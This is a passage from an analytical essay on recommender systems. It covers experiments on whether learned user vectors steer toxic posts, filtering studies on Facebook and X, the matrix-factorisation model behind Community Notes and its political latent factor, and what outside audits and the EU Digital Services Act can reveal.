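The vectors may have affected how many toxic posts users saw only by affecting how many political posts they saw. Users who shared more toxic posts were older and, before the experiment, had engaged more with politics and less with greetings. A model that had learned only who likes political posts would still show these users more toxic posts than others saw. Replacing the vectors would then narrow that gap, as it did in the experiment.

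Kalra repeated the analysis on political posts alone, where most of the toxic material is directed against Muslims. People viewed and shared fewer toxic political posts, and the drop was largest in the top group. But that would also happen if they saw fewer political posts overall. A better test would compare the toxic proportion among the political posts each group saw. If the gap between the groups narrowed on that measure too, the vectors must have held something more specific than an interest in politics.

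The classifier makes the problem worse. Two Hindi-reading students labelled a random set of posts as hateful or not, and Kalra compared Perspective's scores with their labels. She chose a threshold of 0.2 in order to miss few hateful posts, and it gave an F1 score of 0.391. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that are flagged). If recall was close to 1, as she intended, precision was about a quarter, so roughly three in four posts counted as toxic were not hateful by the students' standard.

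One of her examples, a post that calls a list of politicians a procession of thieves, scores 0.361 and counts as toxic, though many readers would take it for ordinary political mockery. Another, which says that anyone who stays silent while their religion is under attack is already dead, scores 0.174 and counts as non-toxic. Random errors would mostly make differences between groups harder to detect. Errors that depend on the subject are more serious, because the classifier may be partly measuring whether a post is a political quarrel.

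The results also change with the threshold. Posts scoring above 0.3 made up 3.0 per cent of control users' views, and random vectors reduced this share by 0.14 percentage points, a much smaller relative fall than at 0.2. Posts scoring above 0.4 made up only 0.3 per cent of views, and random vectors increased this share by 0.03 points. Kalra describes the results at all thresholds as consistent with the main one, but the effect at 0.4 has the opposite sign. On average, TipTop's algorithm seems to have promoted mildly toxic posts and slightly demoted the most toxic ones. These averages do not show whether it also concentrated the most toxic posts among a few users.

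### Humour and other genres

The experiment removed all personalisation at once, so it should also show whether the vectors affected how much humour users saw. Humour made up 5.1 per cent of views before the experiment, slightly less than news, based on genres that TipTop assigns by an undisclosed method. But the paper's text and tables do not report the treatment's effect on humour viewing.

Among users with otherwise similar records, those whose viewing had contained ten percentage points more humour were about half a percentage point more likely to leave the platform. Random vectors made no clear difference to this gap. If fans of humour had depended heavily on the algorithm to find jokes, they might have left in greater numbers without it. However, so few people left that only a large effect would have been detectable, and fans could also have been bored without leaving.

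Kalra reports results for other genres mainly in charts. Good-morning and romantic posts took up about as much of people's feeds as before. Religious posts became more common, and users' exposure to them became more alike, as it did with toxic posts. Kalra also grouped people by how many greetings they had seen in December and found that the random feeds moved both extremes towards the middle, as they had for toxicity. The vectors therefore encoded several kinds of preference, including preferences about toxic posts.

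Among the heaviest viewers of each kind of content, the percentage fall was largest for toxic posts, which Kalra gives as one reason for concentrating on toxicity. This does not show that the vectors encoded toxicity more strongly than other content, because a heavy viewer's share of a rare category can be a larger multiple of the average. Suppose greetings make up 40 per cent of the average feed and 60 per cent of an enthusiast's. Moving the enthusiast to the average cuts that share by a third. If toxic posts make up 7 per cent of the average feed and 14 per cent of a heavy viewer's, the same move cuts the share by half.

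Even if figures existed for the humour genre, they would not settle the matter, because a cruel joke can be both humorous and toxic. The post about thieves suggests that some of the content behind the toxicity results was meant to be funny.

### Experiments that change only the hostile posts

The TipTop experiment altered everything about the feed, so it cannot isolate how users respond to toxicity. Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm unchanged and filtered its output. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, McCrosky, Stalinski and a fourth economist asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension.

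The extension hid toxic posts from some participants. On Facebook, they consumed 23 per cent less content, not counting the posts it hid. The posts they wrote on Facebook and Twitter (now X) also became less toxic on average. On TipTop, by contrast, what people saw had little effect on their sharing. The two results need not conflict, because writing a post publicly is different from forwarding one privately.

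A later experiment on X used a language model to find political posts that supported violence or attacked opponents. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the experiment removed these posts from one group's feeds and promoted them in another's. Participants whose feeds had the posts removed spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. All participants had volunteered in return for 20 dollars and knew that their feeds would change, but not in which direction. TipTop's users did not volunteer, so they are a better guide to ordinary behaviour on that platform.

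Both filtering experiments suggest that hostile posts hold people's attention, so training a model on engagement can lead it to rank them highly. The experiments do not show that this requires a latent feature, since item biases can store an effect that all users share. TipTop's five groups provide the missing evidence that users differ, but that experiment changed the toxic posts along with everything else users saw.

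A single experiment could combine the two approaches. Instead of just removing a probe's toxicity direction c (of length 1) from each user's vector, researchers could set every user to the average position along it:

new p = p − (p · c)c + (μ · c)c

Users would keep the rest of their tastes. In an FFM, the researchers would have to make this change to every set of vectors that interacts with the posts. If the gap between heavy and light viewers narrowed as much as it did on TipTop, the direction would explain the steering. If the gap hardly changed, the model was probably using politics or something else. TipTop would not let Kalra target toxic posts or the users who liked them, because it did not want to seem partisan.

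Feed experiments have also reached different conclusions about political attitudes. Kalra surveyed 8,387 users on subjects such as wealth taxes and affirmative action and found no differences between the treated and control groups, with enough precision to rule out gaps of five percentage points. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. A chronological feed removes the ranking but still depends on the accounts a person follows, so this comparison reveals even less than TipTop's about what the learned vectors contain.

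## Observation of deployed systems: political opinion and divisive content

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses matrix factorisation with a single latent feature. Outsiders can refit the model from public data, and they have found that the feature tracks political opinion. It is the clearest example of an interpretable latent feature in a deployed system.

Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The company, then called Twitter, launched the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

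### One number for each rater and each note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The mean μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's own intercept. The rater's factor fᵤ and the note's factor fₙ are single numbers, so this is ordinary matrix factorisation with bias terms and one latent dimension.

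Community Notes judges each note by its intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for the match between rater and note, fᵤ × fₙ. A recommender would instead use that product to show people the notes that suit them. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below.

The training penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the factors (0.15 against 0.03). Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a factor of +1 or −1. Everyone who rates note A is at +1 and calls it helpful, so fitting these ratings requires iₙ + fₙ = 0.6. The penalty is smallest when iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.5, whereas with equal penalties both would be 0.3. Note B has an average rating of 0.85 from each side, which requires iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0. X would show B but not A, although A has the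 higher average rating.

The 2022 system fitted its model twice. After the first fit, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66 per cent of the time, as well as people whose own notes were rated poorly. This removed about half of the raters and ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all the remaining raters equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality.

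### How the factor came to track politics

The model has room for only one pattern of disagreement, so training fits the one that most reduces the prediction error. On X that pattern is political, even though the model received no political labels. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that notes on political posts receive 76.6 per cent of all ratings. The same formula would presumably produce a different divide on restaurant reviews.

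Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes on Twitter users outside the programme, who stated their party in a survey. People who saw a note chosen by the factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple vote, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful, the figure was 22 per cent. Democrats rated the factorisation's choices about three percentage points more helpful than those of the baseline methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. The notes chosen by the factorisation therefore appealed to both Democrats and Republicans, although the survey did not measure the factor itself.

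Rotation is the main obstacle to interpreting a dimension in longer vectors, but it hardly matters here because a single axis can only be flipped, which reverses the sign of every factor. The data also don't determine the scale of the factors, but the regularisation penalty does.

The zero point is harder to fix. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that subtracting a constant γ from every rater's factor changes no rating if each note's intercept rises by γ times its factor:

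iₙ + fᵤfₙ = (iₙ + γfₙ) + (fᵤ − γ)fₙ

In their example, three reviewers have factors of −0.5, 0 and 2. Note A leans left, with a quality of 0.8 and a factor of −1, and note B leans right, with a quality of 0.6 and a factor of +1. Reviewers rate the notes as follows, on an unbounded scale:

| Reviewer's factor | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

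If γ is 1, the reviewers' positions become −1.5, −1 and 1, and the notes' qualities become −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B. Every rating in the table stays the same, but B now ranks above A. The ratings alone are not enough to identify the neutral reviewer, and therefore the better note.

The penalty again selects one of the possible zero points. Gamba and colleagues prove that, if quality is unrelated to political leaning and the penalty is very light, the zero point lies between the truly neutral position and the average reviewer. In simulations with equal penalties and an average reviewer at 2, the theory predicted a zero point of 0.80, and two estimation methods gave 0.72 and 0.78. A heavier penalty on the intercepts, as in Community Notes, keeps the zero point closer to the neutral position. The proof assumes that a true neutral position exists, which nobody can check on real ratings.

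An axis can therefore have a clear political meaning while its midpoint depends on who volunteers to rate notes and on a setting that engineers chose for other reasons. Similarly, a single axis for toxicity could order users by their taste for toxic posts, but a user at zero would not necessarily be indifferent to them.

### What the factor means in thirteen countries

Twitter developed the model on American ratings, and American politics fits a single left–right line unusually well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted it on 133 million ratings of 1.45 million notes from around the world, up to March 2025. To measure politics independently, they placed X accounts according to the members of parliament each account followed, and used an expert survey of political parties to interpret the positions.

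In the United States, 95.0 per cent of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and 94.6 per cent of those on posts by Democrats had positive ones. Left-leaning raters have negative factors, so the notes they favour appear mostly under posts by Republicans. For American accounts in general, the poster's left–right position predicted the sign of a note's factor with an AUC of 0.822.

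Across the 13 countries with enough data, the AUC averaged 0.808, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. These figures use the main political divide in each country, which is not always left against right. In Japan and Brazil, the Community Notes factor also partly reflected hostility to elites and institutions, so a label that fits the factor in the United States may not fully describe it in those countries.

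Most of this evidence concerns the people who wrote the posts, not the raters, whose politics X does not record. The closest check on the raters uses the news outlets they cite in their own notes. In the United States, an outlet's political leaning, as judged by a media-rating organisation, correlated at 0.744 with the factors of the contributors who cited it.

Because a note needs support from both sides, the system publishes fewer notes on the most divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the notes on four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

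| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, the system showed 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. The study did not check whether the unpublished election notes were accurate, so part of the gap may come from inaccurate notes that the system rightly held back. But the rule would also hold back an accurate note that only one side accepts.

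### A second axis of disagreement

In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, which lowered the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept a single factor because more factors risked overfitting with only 3,261 raters and made the model harder to interpret and replicate. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the test on far more data. The table shows their held-out error from a fit to 55.7 million ratings.

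| Factors per rater and note | Error |
|---|---|
| None (intercepts only) | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second factor reduced the error by 6 per cent, about a quarter of the gain from the first, and the third added almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos also fitted two factors to randomly shuffled ratings. These did not improve predictions, yet they split the variance 50/50. A large share of the variance is therefore no evidence that a latent feature is real, and accuracy on new ratings is a better test.

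To interpret the axes, they fitted two factors to a larger set of 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. They rotated the axes so that the first accounted for the most variation, then looked at where notes on ten topics fell. Notes on immigration, elections and guns spread almost entirely along the first axis, which they interpreted as left versus right. Notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lay furthest out on the second, which they called trust in institutions.

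The second name is weaker. The researchers chose it after seeing where topics fell on the axis, so it is open to the same hindsight bias as the names given to film dimensions. They also did not directly measure anyone's trust in institutions, and they acknowledge that part of the axis may reflect region or language. Even the first axis does not match the left–right divide perfectly, because notes about guns and about Israel and Gaza fell on the opposite side from notes about climate and immigration.

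Another experiment shows that a second kind of disagreement exists. Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine, learned two factors for each rater from the other eight topics, and froze them. They then fitted factors for the removed notes to half of those notes' ratings and predicted the other half. The second factor cut the error by 0.064 for COVID-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did for either topic. When they shuffled the second factor among raters, the gain disappeared. So raters' views on other topics carry over to these two in a way that one axis doesn't capture. But the second axis in this experiment correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main fit, so it may not be the axis they named.

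A note's position on the second axis is related to whether X publishes it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest to zero on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. A one-dimensional model represents the furthest notes as weakly political with low general appeal, and barely captures the group of raters who like them. Adding a dimension would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts are just as low in the two-dimensional fit.

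X's live system still uses one factor per model. According to the Community Notes documentation, it runs several versions of the model on different slices of the ratings, such as one for countries where the programme is well established and another for places where it launched recently. Andreou and Sirivianos also list separate single-factor models for topics and groups of raters, and a rule that a note's factor must be below 0.5 in absolute value.

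Meta based its notes system on X's code. According to Meta's account in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a note reaches consensus when contributors who disagreed about earlier notes rate it helpful. The algorithm also takes into account whether those contributors are likely to differ on similar topics, which could detect some disagreements that a single overall axis misses.

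### From rating notes to recommending posts

The factorisation in Community Notes, a live system, learns political opinion from behaviour alone. The result may not carry over fully to a feed recommender, which learns from clicks and replies instead of explicit judgements and spreads what it learns over many dimensions.

*Bridging Systems*, a 2023 paper on ranking methods that reward agreement across divides, describes feed recommenders' vectors as positions in a space that characterises users' past behaviour and "by implication, their opinions, preferences, and worldview". The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, though it is a reasonable inference from how the vectors arise.

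Researchers have also built models specifically to find political positions in social media data. *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter* (2017) factorises users' links to each other and to content, and places users and content on a continuous political scale. *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades* (2021) learns a space with four ideological axes from the way posts spread. Both show that behaviour on Twitter contains political information, but because the models were designed to extract it, they do not show how much an ordinary engagement model would store.

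The probes that predicted political party from Facebook Likes and from ratings of television shows are better evidence for ordinary models, although neither used vectors from a live feed.

### What audits of the feed can show

Auditors without access to a platform's vectors can compare its feed with a simpler ranking of similar posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. About 800 users, recruited in early 2023, judged posts from both versions of their own feed. Of the political posts, 62 per cent in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38 per cent. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm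 selected.

The audit shows that the ranking amplified anger, but bias terms can do this without a latent feature for anger. The weights the company chooses can also do this, since giving replies a high weight favours posts that start arguments.

An audit would have to report how much results vary between users, as well as the average, to separate these explanations from a learned taste. Even wide variation might reflect only differences in users' interest in politics, which auditors could check by comparing political posts alone.

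Auditors would also need to control for the accounts each person follows, since someone who follows angry politicians will see more anger under any ranking. The Indian experiment that replaced users' vectors avoided part of this problem by changing the model, which outside auditors cannot do.

Missing posts can distort observational studies as well. By the time Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected their data, 33.4 per cent of posts with a published note had disappeared, compared with 15.1 per cent of posts with only unpublished notes. Among the surviving American posts with proposed notes, 12.9 per cent of those by right-leaning authors had a published note, compared with 8.3 per cent of those by left-leaning authors. If left-leaning authors delete posts with published notes more often, that could explain part of the gap, so the researchers decline to conclude that the system flags right-leaning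 authors more.

### What outsiders can inspect

Community Notes is unusually open because X publishes its algorithm and data for anyone to audit. The release does not include the notes' factors, but researchers can estimate them by running the model on the published ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this, and their estimated intercepts predicted with an AUC of 0.92 which notes X had marked as helpful, so their copy of the model closely resembled the original.

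X publishes the data but keeps only the latest version online, and the usable part shrank from about 213 million ratings in June 2026 to 56 million in early July. Andreou and Sirivianos can no longer download the ratings behind their main results, and neither can anyone who wants to check those results.

Outsiders know much less about the vectors in X's main feed. Twitter published part of the feed's code in 2023, but *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a commentary republished by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, called the release "highly redacted" and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that companies generally can't release the learned models because of privacy concerns. Those concerns are well founded, because a probe can easily infer a user's sexual orientation or political party from their vector.

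The feed code that X published in 2026 shows how the system calculates with vectors. What the vectors encode depends on the learned numbers, which come from engagement records. The notes system is easy to study because X publishes the ratings. An equivalent release for the feed would have to include records of who viewed and shared what.

Meta says that its Facebook feed system uses thousands of "signals", such as likes and comments, to predict what each person will find relevant. The explanation covers the model's inputs and outputs, but not the features in between.

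Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most important criteria and explain their relative importance. A platform can comply by stating that it ranks posts by a user's past likes and shares. The article does not require it to publish learned vectors or find out whether they encode political opinion or a preference for abusive content.

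A platform could release the vectors and average engagement of a sample of widely seen public posts. Researchers could then probe the post vectors for toxicity without seeing any user's vector. If the vectors do encode toxicity, researchers would still need user data, or a platform willing to run the analysis for them, to learn which users receive more toxic posts because of it.
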